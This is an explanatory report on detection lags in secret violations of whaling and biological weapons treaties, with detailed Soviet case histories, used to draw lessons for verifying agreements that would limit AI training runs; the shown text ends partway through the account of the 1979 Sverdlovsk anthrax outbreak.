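# How long secret treaty violations went undetected, and what that implies for agreements on AI

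## What detection lag means and why it matters for agreements on AI

As with arms control, an international agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence would raise the question of how long a state could break it in secret. Detection lag is the time from the start of a violation to a stated later stage, such as the day another government becomes sure of the breach. Violations of agreements on whaling, biological weapons, missiles, nuclear material and ozone-depleting chemicals have stayed secret for anywhere from months to decades. These older cases are the nearest thing to evidence, because no treaty that limits the training of AI models is in force.

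A detection lag that is tolerable under one agreement can be ruinous under another. A factory that makes a banned chemical does more damage the longer it runs, so closing it after five years still prevents further damage. The computation that produces a powerful AI model may take only a few months, and a state caught after that would still have the model.

### The stages of detection

Suppose State A and State B have signed an agreement that bans training runs (the computations that produce AI models) above a certain size, and State A breaks it. The dates in this timeline are invented.

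| Stage | Meaning | Invented example | Lag from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The violating state does the first thing that the agreement forbids | 1 March 2030: State A begins a banned run, which ends on 30 June | – |
| Suspicion | An outside party has evidence of a breach but cannot exclude an innocent explanation | 1 September 2030: analysts in State B notice unexplained electricity use at an industrial park | 6 months |
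| Finding | An outside government or inspectorate concludes, at least privately, that a breach occurred | 1 June 2031: an engineer from the site hands State B internal documents | 15 months |
| Exposure | The breach becomes public with evidence behind it | 1 March 2032: State B publishes the documents | 2 years |
| Admission | The violating state concedes the breach | 1 March 2038: a new government in State A acknowledges the run | 8 years |

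This violation has four correct detection lags, ranging from six months to eight years, depending on which stage counts as detection. A lag therefore means little unless the stage is stated. If six months for one treaty and eight years for another were measured to different stages, comparing them would not show which treaty had the better inspectors. Stages can also occur out of order or not at all. A defector may go to a newspaper before any government has reached a finding, and a violating state may never admit the violation.

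Finding a violation does not by itself stop it. The response lag is the time from the finding to an action that stops or reverses the violation. In the example, State B withholds the documents for nine months, perhaps to protect the engineer, and State A closes the site only after sanctions, on 1 December 2032, so the response lag is 18 months.

The start of the lag also needs care, because it depends on what the agreement forbids. If State A also had a duty to report its large data centres, and it began building this one in secret in March 2028, the violation started two years earlier and the lag to a finding grows from 15 months to 39. State B has performed no worse, and the stricter rule gave it two years in which it could have caught State A before any training began.

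### How states check on one another

Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Most regimes combine a few basic tools. A declaration is a party's own report of its sites, materials or activities, and inspectors visit those sites to compare what is there with the report. National technical means are a state's own methods of monitoring another state without access to its territory, such as satellites and signals interception. Insiders are employees, contractors or local residents who tell an outsider what they have seen.

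Some of these tools work only with the consent of the state under scrutiny. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods for AI along this line. Five need little or no cooperation: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need access. The remaining two, automatic location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, need rules about how manufacturers design the hardware. (Wasil and colleagues file whistleblowers under national technical means. Here the term keeps its narrower sense of remote collection.)

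Nuclear policy has two separate traditions of verification, which writers on AI often conflate, as Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)*. In one, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In the other, rival states check each other under arms control treaties, using whatever protocol they can agree on, from very intrusive inspections to entirely remote monitoring.

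Treaties vary greatly in how much checking they allow. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties never agreed on a verification protocol, scored 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than treaties on low-risk ones, but Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores mainly to politics, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks of each other. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what each treaty provides for rather than how quickly violators were caught.

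Checking what a party has declared is also a different job from searching for what it has not. An inspector at a declared reactor can count the fuel against a list. To find an undeclared site, meaning a facility that a party was obliged to report and did not, the inspector has a whole country to search. The IAEA calls the first task verifying the correctness of a declaration and the second verifying its completeness. In 1993 it began a programme to improve its ability to do both, which led to a new model protocol in 1997 that gave inspectors wider legal authority. Inspectors still cannot confirm completeness directly, so even the agency's most favourable verdict on a country, that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, rests partly on having found no indication of undeclared material or activities.

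Verifying an AI agreement would likewise involve both checking what the chips in declared data centres are computing and finding out whether undeclared data centres exist. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably not do the first unless the chips kept activity logs. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect a state working alone to learn the general outline of a rival's activities, such as its investment in computing and power, but not the details of its computations.

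### What a training run consists of

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training. During training, chips pass data through the model, measure how far the output falls short of a target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the cycle an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, and the largest have grown since.

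That much calculation needs many specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a run achieves 40% of that peak, 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Fleets mix several kinds of chip, so analysts measure their combined computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

The chips need electricity, nearly all of which they give off as heat. The run also needs engineers to design it and keep it going, technicians to run the building, and managers to buy the hardware, and any of these people could become an insider source. It needs data too, which is easy to copy and leaves little physical trace. Harack and colleagues regard compute as the easiest technical input to control because, unlike data and algorithms, it is a physical asset.

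Training an AI model produces a set of files, the model's weights. These are harder to confiscate than nuclear material because a state that surrenders them may have kept a copy, whereas inspectors who seize eight kilograms of plutonium know that the state no longer has it.

### What an AI agreement might restrict

Proposals for agreements on AI mostly target the size of training runs, the data centres that could host them, or the research that makes them more effective.

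The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low enough that they would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly released models of 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On the assumptions used above, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

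Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of compute can produce, which weakens any fixed threshold over time. They therefore propose restricting research too, both work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would undermine verification. Much of the checking on research would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. This looks like the hardest part of the draft to enforce, since a few people working on a good idea about algorithms don't need a facility that satellites could detect.

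Rules on data centres would limit their size, location, number or networking. Such rules have the advantage that, as in the earlier hypothetical timeline, a violation begins when construction does, well before a model exists.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this could be verified now. Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The disagreement probably comes partly from their premises. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed the worst: that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that inspectors must check even military and intelligence uses of AI without learning any secrets.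 Inspectors would have an easier job under a blunt ban on large training runs, with the world's chips gathered into monitored facilities, but governments would have to concede much more to sign it.

### What "in time" means

Detection comes in time if others can still stop the violator from gaining what the agreement was meant to deny it. That brings in the response as well as the discovery:

*lag from start to finding + response lag < time from start to the forbidden advantage*

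In the invented example the left side is 15 + 18 = 33 months. State A had its model after four.

The IAEA quantifies this idea for nuclear safeguards. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for material still inside irradiated reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched or natural uranium. These estimates assume that the state has a conversion plant ready and has already built and tested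 the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

The conversion time determines how often inspectors need to check. A monthly check might reveal missing spent fuel soon enough, but it could reveal missing plutonium metal three weeks too late.

These goals began as figures that an advisory group proposed to the IAEA in 1977 for four parameters: the quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered the figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

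The nearest counterpart for AI is the standard of "early and reliable" warning that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024, borrowing from a 1946 American report on atomic energy. "Early" means that others detect non-compliance before the violator has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and "reliable" means that they would very probably detect it. The standard takes a suitable form but has no numbers yet. A FLOP threshold could serve as a rough significant quantity, but there is no agreed conversion time, which would estimate how long a state needs to turn its chips into a model that gives it a meaningful lead. Without that estimate, nobody can say how often inspectors should visit. The definition also leaves out false alarms, which the 1977 group included, so a regime could meet the standard while making so many false accusations that states stopped acting on its warnings.

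### Where proposals stand in late 2026

Governments have not come close to a treaty of this kind. The main diplomatic result of the year is a channel between the United States and China for AI-related incidents. The two countries agreed to it in September, along with a dialogue planned for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these arrangements have no verification or enforcement mechanisms and do not amount to arms control. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other.

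Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met again in Shenzhen in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what anyone may train. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

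The G20 offers little more for now. Before the December summit in Miami, a White House official said the United States planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency to agree common safeguards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports this plan but cautions that it needs the support of both the United States and China.

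Work on verification has gone ahead even though there is no treaty yet. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, and includes a verification plan and a separate supplement on covert projects.

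On 24 November the Safe AI Forum released Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which is closer to what the US and Chinese governments might discuss. It starts from past cooperation between the countries and examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that the other side can check. It sets out three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It also considers how the two countries could develop the tools in a way both would trust. Shih and colleagues caution that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding practical arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry.

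## Soviet whaling and three decades of false catch reports

Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in December 1946, and it came into force in November 1948. Its members meet as the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to set catch limits, seasons, minimum lengths and lists of protected species. The convention had almost none of the verification tools described above. Each government reported its own catch to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics. The only check at sea was an inspector on every factory ship, the large vessel where crews cut up whales brought in by smaller catcher boats. Each country supplied the inspectors for its own ships.

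The Soviet Union signed the convention and began breaking it in 1948/49, the first Antarctic season after it took effect. Norwegians had sailed on the factory ship *Slava* for its first two seasons, and the illegal catches started after they left, according to *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011). The paper draws on interviews with former whalers and on reports that Moscow kept secret until the 1990s.

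### The production plan

The Soviet state owned the whaling fleets, and its planners gave each one monthly and yearly production targets. Workers who met the target earned a bonus of 25% of their salary, and beating it by a fifth raised the bonus to 60%. Planners then often set the next year's target near the level the fleet had just reached. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons in 1961–62 and produced about 141,900, so its target for the following season rose to 138,150. The tonnage was the weight of whole whales as caught, so a carcass still counted toward the bonus if it rotted and the crew threw it overboard.

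Legal catches could not supply these amounts for long. In 1966, the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them (73%) in violation of the rules, and still missed its target. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham 2014) quotes these figures from a secret report by inspectors.

Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist on the factory ship *Sovetskaya Ukraina*, complained to the authorities and lost eight months' pay. He kept writing letters, and eventually the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov, called him and some colleagues to Moscow. According to *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2009), Ishkov offered to stop the whaling the next day if the biologists could say what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. They couldn't, and they left knowing that the illegal catches were official policy.

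### Two sets of records

The fleets recorded their real catch carefully, because scientists and administrators at home used the data. For each whale, the crew and the ship's biologists filled in a "whale passport" giving its species, sex, length and position. During the season, the national inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling went through these records daily or weekly and prepared a falsified version for foreigners. They deleted calves, nursing mothers and whales caught in closed areas, and either deleted protected species or relabelled them as fin, sei or minke whales, which were mostly legal. They left in a few violations to make the records look realistic. The ministry in Moscow then seems to have combined the fleets' figures so that the total for each legal species stayed within the quota.

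These substitutions probably explain why the Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it killed. The fleets came home with oil and meat from protected whales, and could account for it on paper by inventing fin whales. Mikhalev saw a substitution with the first whale of his career, a Bryde's whale killed in the Gulf of Aden. The senior biologist logged it as a sei whale on the orders of the KGB commissar aboard. Bryde's whales live only in warm water, so an honest entry would have led people to ask why an Antarctic fleet was hunting there.

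Inspectors had little reason to object. They worked for the same ministry as the whalers and received the same bonuses, and one was the son of Alexei Solyanik, the most successful fleet commander. In their report for 1967, the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing the number of violations. That season the fleet killed 132 right whales, a protected species, and the inspectors imposed a fine for only one of them. Some inspectors did try to stop violations. In 1968, one cabled Moscow that the *Vladivostok* fleet was killing protected bowhead whales, but the ministry took two weeks to order the captain to stop.

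### How many whales

These are the Soviet catches in the Antarctic from 1946 to 1986, as Ivashchenko and colleagues give them:

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Others | 1,558 | 2,873 |
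| Total | 185,768 | 338,336 |

(The paper gives the reported total as 185,778, but its species figures add up to ten fewer.) In the North Pacific the Soviet Union killed some 24,600 more whales than it reported, which brings the worldwide difference to about 177,000. That figure understates the cheating, because invented fin whales offset some of the unreported humpbacks, and whales reported with a false length or sex do not add to the difference.

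Some false entries led the IWC to change its rules for the worse. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported males instead. Other members concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so the commission lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which by then were the depleted sex.

The humpback catches of 1961 became the best-known example of the fraud. The historian Ryan Jones writes in *The Soviet Union decimated whales — but its scientists were a crucial ally* that Soviet fleets killed 9,619 humpbacks south of New Zealand that year and reported 302. The true number was probably higher. *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union* (Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, 2009) lists 12,529 humpbacks for the 1960–61 Antarctic season. The *Slava* took 4,046 and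 the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* 5,573, which add up to 9,619, so the popular figure apparently leaves out the 2,910 that a third fleet killed. The catch in the previous season was slightly larger, at 12,945.

People on land noticed the effects almost at once. Whaling stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand hunted the same humpbacks as they migrated along the coast. The station at Tangalooma in Queensland filled its quota of 660 in 1960, but caught 591 in 1961 and 68 in 1962. New Zealand's catch fell from 361 to 80 to 32 over the same years, and the stations in both countries closed.

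### What other whalers and scientists suspected

Whalers from other countries were talking about Soviet cheating in the early 1950s, within about five years of the start, because they had seen Soviet ships killing whales out of season. A British whaler, H. K. Salvesen, tried to organise a boycott of an IWC meeting in Moscow over it. Ivashchenko and Clapham note that under-reporting was still fairly small then, so some of the suspicion may have come from general distrust of the Soviet Union.

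The closest anyone came to a finding of violations was in 1960, about 11 years after the false reports began. Norwegian whaling companies and authorities met that year to discuss the terms on which Norway might rejoin the convention, which it had left in a dispute over quotas. Someone at the meetings charged that the Soviet delegates voted for strict limits because their own fleets ignored them and only their competitors were bound. The charge was right about both the conduct and the motive. But Norway never raised it with the IWC because it feared that the Soviet Union would walk out and end any hope of an agreement.

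More evidence of false reporting emerged in the early 1960s, when the IWC asked three independent scientists to assess Antarctic whale stocks. In every other country's data, the catch per unit of hunting effort and the average length of the whales were falling steadily. Sidney Holt, one of the three, described the Soviet figures as "all over the place." Solyanik told Holt that the committee should not waste too much time trying to make sense of them. The scientists set most of the Soviet data aside and analysed the rest. This was a reasonable way to estimate whale stocks, but it meant they treated the irregular figures as noise rather than as a sign of fraud.

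In 1965 the Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough came closest to proving the case. Humpbacks south of Australia were dying much faster than the known catches could explain, and he concluded that someone was killing large numbers illegally. Two whale tags supported his conclusion. Researchers used to mark whales by firing numbered steel tags into them, and whalers returned any they found when cutting up a carcass. In 1962 the Soviet Union had returned one tag as coming from a sperm whale and another as coming from a fin whale, but the tagging records showed that both had been fired into humpbacks. Chittleborough published all this without naming the country, and nobody at the IWC followed it up.

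The false reports went unchallenged partly because the convention gave members a way to report their own infractions but not anyone else's. Whaling countries resisted changing that, and some had catches of their own to hide. No one guessed the scale of the fraud, though the size of the Soviet fleet was the best clue. From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to limit itself to a fifth of the Antarctic catch, which two factory fleets could easily have taken, yet in the same period it went from two fleets to four. Other governments seem to have attributed this to the oddities of a planned economy. A standard history of whaling, written before the fraud was exposed, even used the reported catches to calculate that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it. Comparing declared output with production capacity requires no access to the ships, and the same comparison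 could be made for declarations of computing use, but it only helps if someone treats a mismatch as a reason to investigate.

### Seventeen years to put observers aboard

Norway proposed international observers on factory ships in the mid-1950s. The Soviet government knew what the observers would find. Citing a meeting in Moscow, Soviet scientists wrote in a secret report on the 1961–62 season that 60% of the Soviet Antarctic catch violated the rules. They expected the fleet to lose all of that illegal catch if observers came.

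Soviet delegates never rejected the observer scheme outright, but they kept insisting that something else be settled first. While Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention, Moscow said that a scheme would be worthless until every whaling country was bound. When those countries returned, it wanted to wait until all five Antarctic whaling nations had ratified their agreement on quotas. Ishkov said that observers on Soviet ships would have to come from communist countries. The IWC agreed draft rules anyway in 1963, but the Soviet Union then insisted on renegotiating its quota before accepting them, while Japan refused to discuss quotas until the rules were in place. The 1963 agreement expired in 1966 before any observer had sailed. Members argued for several more years about whether to include whaling stations on land, accepted a new scheme in 1971, and put it into operation in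 1972.

The response lag, counted from the Norwegian charge of 1960, was about 12 years. Calling the scheme a response is generous, since Norway had proposed it before 1960 and no one ever formally accused the Soviet Union. The scheme largely worked. The huge unrestricted catches stopped, although by then far fewer whales were left to catch.

Smaller violations continued, because the arrangement put Japanese observers on Soviet ships and Soviet observers on Japanese ones. The Japanese observers came from the whaling industry, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Officers sometimes invited an observer to a cabin for food and vodka while the crew hauled up an illegal whale. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes one such case in the North Pacific, involving a blue whale. The crews of the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* had names for the tricks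 they still used. "Green whales" were killed but left out of the records, and "air whales" were invented entries that made the books balance. The crews might log three small minke whales as two larger ones.

For years scientists assumed that the catch data from 1972 onwards were accurate. Mikhalev noticed that the reported lengths of minke whales had an odd distribution, and in 2009 he and two colleagues told the IWC that the falsification had continued with observers aboard. By then the violations were up to 37 years old.

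### Yablokov's speech and the hidden records

A chance conversation exposed the main fraud. In 1992 a South African biologist, Peter Best, complained that he had too few southern right whale fetuses to write a paper on the species' pregnancies. An American colleague, Robert Brownell, mentioned the problem to Alexei Yablokov, a whale biologist who was advising President Boris Yeltsin on science and the environment. Yablokov said he could supply data on several hundred fetuses, even though whalers had been forbidden to hunt right whales since 1935.

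In November 1993, Yablokov told a conference of marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas, that the Soviet Union had been whaling illegally on a vast scale for decades. (Clapham and Ivashchenko date the speech to December, but Holt's foreword to IFAW's *Commercial Whaling* (1994), written only a few months after the speech, gives November.) The illegal whaling was thus exposed about 45 years after it began. The speech came 21 years after the largest catches had ended and six years after the last Soviet whaling fleet stopped work, so it could not save any whales from that campaign.

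It also counts as an admission because the speaker was a presidential adviser, though it came from Russia rather than the Soviet Union, and the Russian government was not entirely comfortable with it. As late as 2008, Berzin's editors noted in his memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, that Russian officials rarely discussed the subject and wanted to review any interpretation of what they called "alternative catch data".

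The speech established that the reports were false, but replacing them required records that were supposed to have been destroyed. Under Soviet rules, the whale passports went to research institutes, which burned them once the scientists had written their reports. Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist and inspector on the *Yuri Dolgorukiy* fleet, thought this wasted good data and secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering 15 years of whaling. *Science* reported that one biologist hid his records in a potato cellar. None of these people could safely have sent their data abroad at the time. Alfred Berzin, who ran the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, condemned the whaling in reports that the authorities stamped secret. At the same time, he served as the regional censor's expert on whaling and was responsible for preventing leaks.

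Corrected catches for the Antarctic appeared within a few years, but those for the North Pacific took two decades. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2013) draws on newly discovered industry reports and identifies false figures for eight of the 12 species hunted there. Even the secret reports had to be checked against each other. For the 1968 season of the *Vladivostok* fleet, the scientists' and inspectors' reports both list bowheads, along with 182 fin whales and 37 sei whales. The fleet's production report, which was also classified, lists no bowheads, but 260 fin whales and 106 sei whales. It is still unclear why anyone would lie in a secret document to their own ministry.

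### Testing the reported lengths

Japanese whalers also falsified their reports, and their figures can be used to test how much an outsider can learn from declarations alone. Until 1972 it was illegal to kill a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compares the lengths Japan reported for females in the Southern Hemisphere with the true lengths from Tormosov's records.

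| Length of female | Japan, 1960–71 | *Yuri Dolgorukiy*, 1960–71 | Japan, 1972–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11.1 m | 97 | 5,090 | 1,125 |
| 11.1–11.5 m | 16 | 293 | 388 |
| 11.6–12.0 m | 5,133 | 129 | 131 |
| Over 12.0 m | 553 | 24 | 21 |
| Total | 5,799 | 5,536 | 1,665 |

Before 1972, Japan reported that 5,686 of its 5,799 females, or 98.1%, were of legal size (the paper's abstract mistakenly gives 98.5%). In the Soviet records, 153 of 5,536 females, or 2.8%, were of legal size.

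A chi-squared test measures how far such a difference exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose that both countries had hunted the same whales in the same way and measured them honestly. Of all 11,335 females, 5,839 were supposedly legal, or 51.5%, so Japan should have had about 2,987 legal females. It reported 2,699 more than that. The test squares this gap, divides it by the expected number in each of the four groups (legal and undersized females for each country), and adds up the results:

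*2,699² × (1/2,987 + 1/2,812 + 1/2,852 + 1/2,684) ≈ 10,300*

If the fleets differed only by chance, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in 20. Clapham and Ivashchenko published a smaller value, 3,716, apparently because they compared legal females with all females instead of with undersized ones. Both values are far above 3.84, so their conclusion still holds.

The test establishes that the two sets of lengths differ, but not that Japan's are false. Geography does not explain the gap, because both countries caught nearly all their females north of 50° south. A Japanese preference for big whales does not explain it either, since Soviet crews had targets to meet and also wanted the biggest animals. Clapham and Ivashchenko also stress that the legal-sized share of Japan's females dropped to 9.1% once observers were aboard. The observers may not explain all of that drop, because the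 minimum length fell to 9.2 metres in the same year. Japanese crews could then hunt smaller females openly and no longer had a reason to exaggerate their lengths.

A simpler check doesn't require Soviet records. Japan reported 16 females in the half-metre just below the limit and 5,133 in the half-metre just above it, a ratio of about 1 to 320. Honest gunners who tried to spare small whales would have produced some imbalance, but they had to judge length by eye at sea and could not have done so accurately enough to produce one this large.

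This was visible in the reported figures in the 1960s, and people noticed it. The IWC's Scientific Committee complained in 1964 that whalers were reporting unnaturally many whales at or just above the minimum lengths. The amount of oil per whale was also suspiciously low. In 1965 the commission recorded "massive evidence" that whalers were violating the minimum length for sperm whales on a large scale, but it named no country and took no action.

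Nobody could have learned from the reported lengths how small the whales really were or how many went unreported. Exaggerating a whale's length produced a strange measurement, but Soviet fleets hid most of their humpbacks by leaving them out of the reports, which left no measurement to question. Chittleborough could infer from death rates and two misreported tags that large illegal catches were taking place. Even he was shocked by the total in the hidden records, which established that the Soviet Union had killed more than 48,000 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere and reported 2,710.

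## Biopreparat, a banned weapons programme inside civilian biology

The whaling treaty required reports, which Soviet whalers falsified, but the Biological Weapons Convention required none when it took effect. It opened for signature in April 1972, came into force in March 1975, and forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain or transfer biological weapons. Britain's original draft had also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A party that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Parties could also keep pathogens for vaccines, defence and other peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justified, but the convention set no numerical limits.

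The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of it at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention. When the convention took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union could break it just by continuing this programme.

### Building Biopreparat

Soviet biology lagged well behind Western biology in the late 1960s, and some scientists saw military money as the way to catch up. One of them was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist who advised the Politburo. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, takes this from Vladimir Pasechnik, a later defector who had heard about the memorandum from friends.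 Ovchinnikov reportedly also said that the Central Committee would never fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Several former weapons scientists thought he had little interest in weapons and wanted the influence that came with the budget.

In 1971 the Soviet government issued a top-secret edict that gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which would have given any new institute a respectable reason to exist. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected the sites, dates Biopreparat to 1973. Kelly (2002), *The Trilateral Agreement*, describes it as a "civilian" cover for weapons research, development and production within the Soviet Ministry of Health.

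Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme, and the others belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a slightly higher total, with five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover.

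Estimates of the workforce vary more, partly because they measure different things. Wright's (2001) obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, mentions several thousand scientists and technicians at Biopreparat. The magazine article *Planning a Plague* puts its whole staff at 25,000. The largest figure, up to 65,000, covers the entire programme from 1928 to 1992. It comes from a book review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

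The scientists tried to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons, for example by giving them resistance to antibiotics or altering their surfaces so that vaccines would not work. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, mainly aircraft sprays and bomblets. Its stockpiles still consisted of older strains that had not been genetically modified. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles, despite reports of one, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

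The programme deliberately kept much of its capacity idle. At least seven or eight plants were meant to begin production if war approached, and together they could have started making agents by the thousand tons within a year of an order. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. An outsider looking for a large stockpile or a busy weapons factory could therefore have missed most of what made the programme dangerous.

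### Who was allowed to know

The Soviet Union classified its biological programme more highly than its nuclear one, because treaties forbade it to have biological weapons but not nuclear ones. Staff needed a special "F clearance", which few officials held at first. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions or how the armed forces meant to use the weapons.

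Zilinskas gives an example of how well these compartments worked. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners and analysts about strategy and weapons. The two resulting volumes discuss nuclear, chemical and conventional arms at length, but the words "biology" and "biological" never appear. Some of those interviewed may have known about the programme and kept quiet, though Zilinskas thinks very few people on the General Staff had been told about it.

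Laboratory staff also needed a reason to break a treaty their government had signed, so the KGB told them at compulsory briefings that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. Some found this crude, but they had little means of checking it. The FBI and the US Army had spread the same story through a double agent, who told Moscow after November 1969 that the American programme was continuing. Washington stopped the operation in 1971. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the operation did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

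### First suspicions and the outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In September 1975, six months after the convention took effect, a British newspaper reported that the Russians were suspected of violating it. A report in June 1976 mentioned six suspect plants. In its public report *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the United States had monitored the Soviet programme for decades. But this monitoring had not revealed the programme's size, and the American accusations of the 1980s turned out to be too modest.

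The best clue before 1989 came from an accident. In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published a vague report of a germ accident. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American files, which begin with a CIA report dated 15 October. The CIA report treated a weapons accident as one possibility and found too little evidence to blame the deaths on illegal storage.

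Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and noticed that the defence minister had visited the city. National technical means had collected these signs, but nobody recognised their importance until the émigrés supplied a place and a date.

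The *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department has since published, shows that by mid-March 1980 most of the American intelligence community saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active biological weapons programme. The State Department dissented in part. It accepted that the accident provided evidence of weapons stocks but doubted that there was enough to establish current production. Since the convention also prohibits stocks, the dissenters too believed that there had been a breach.

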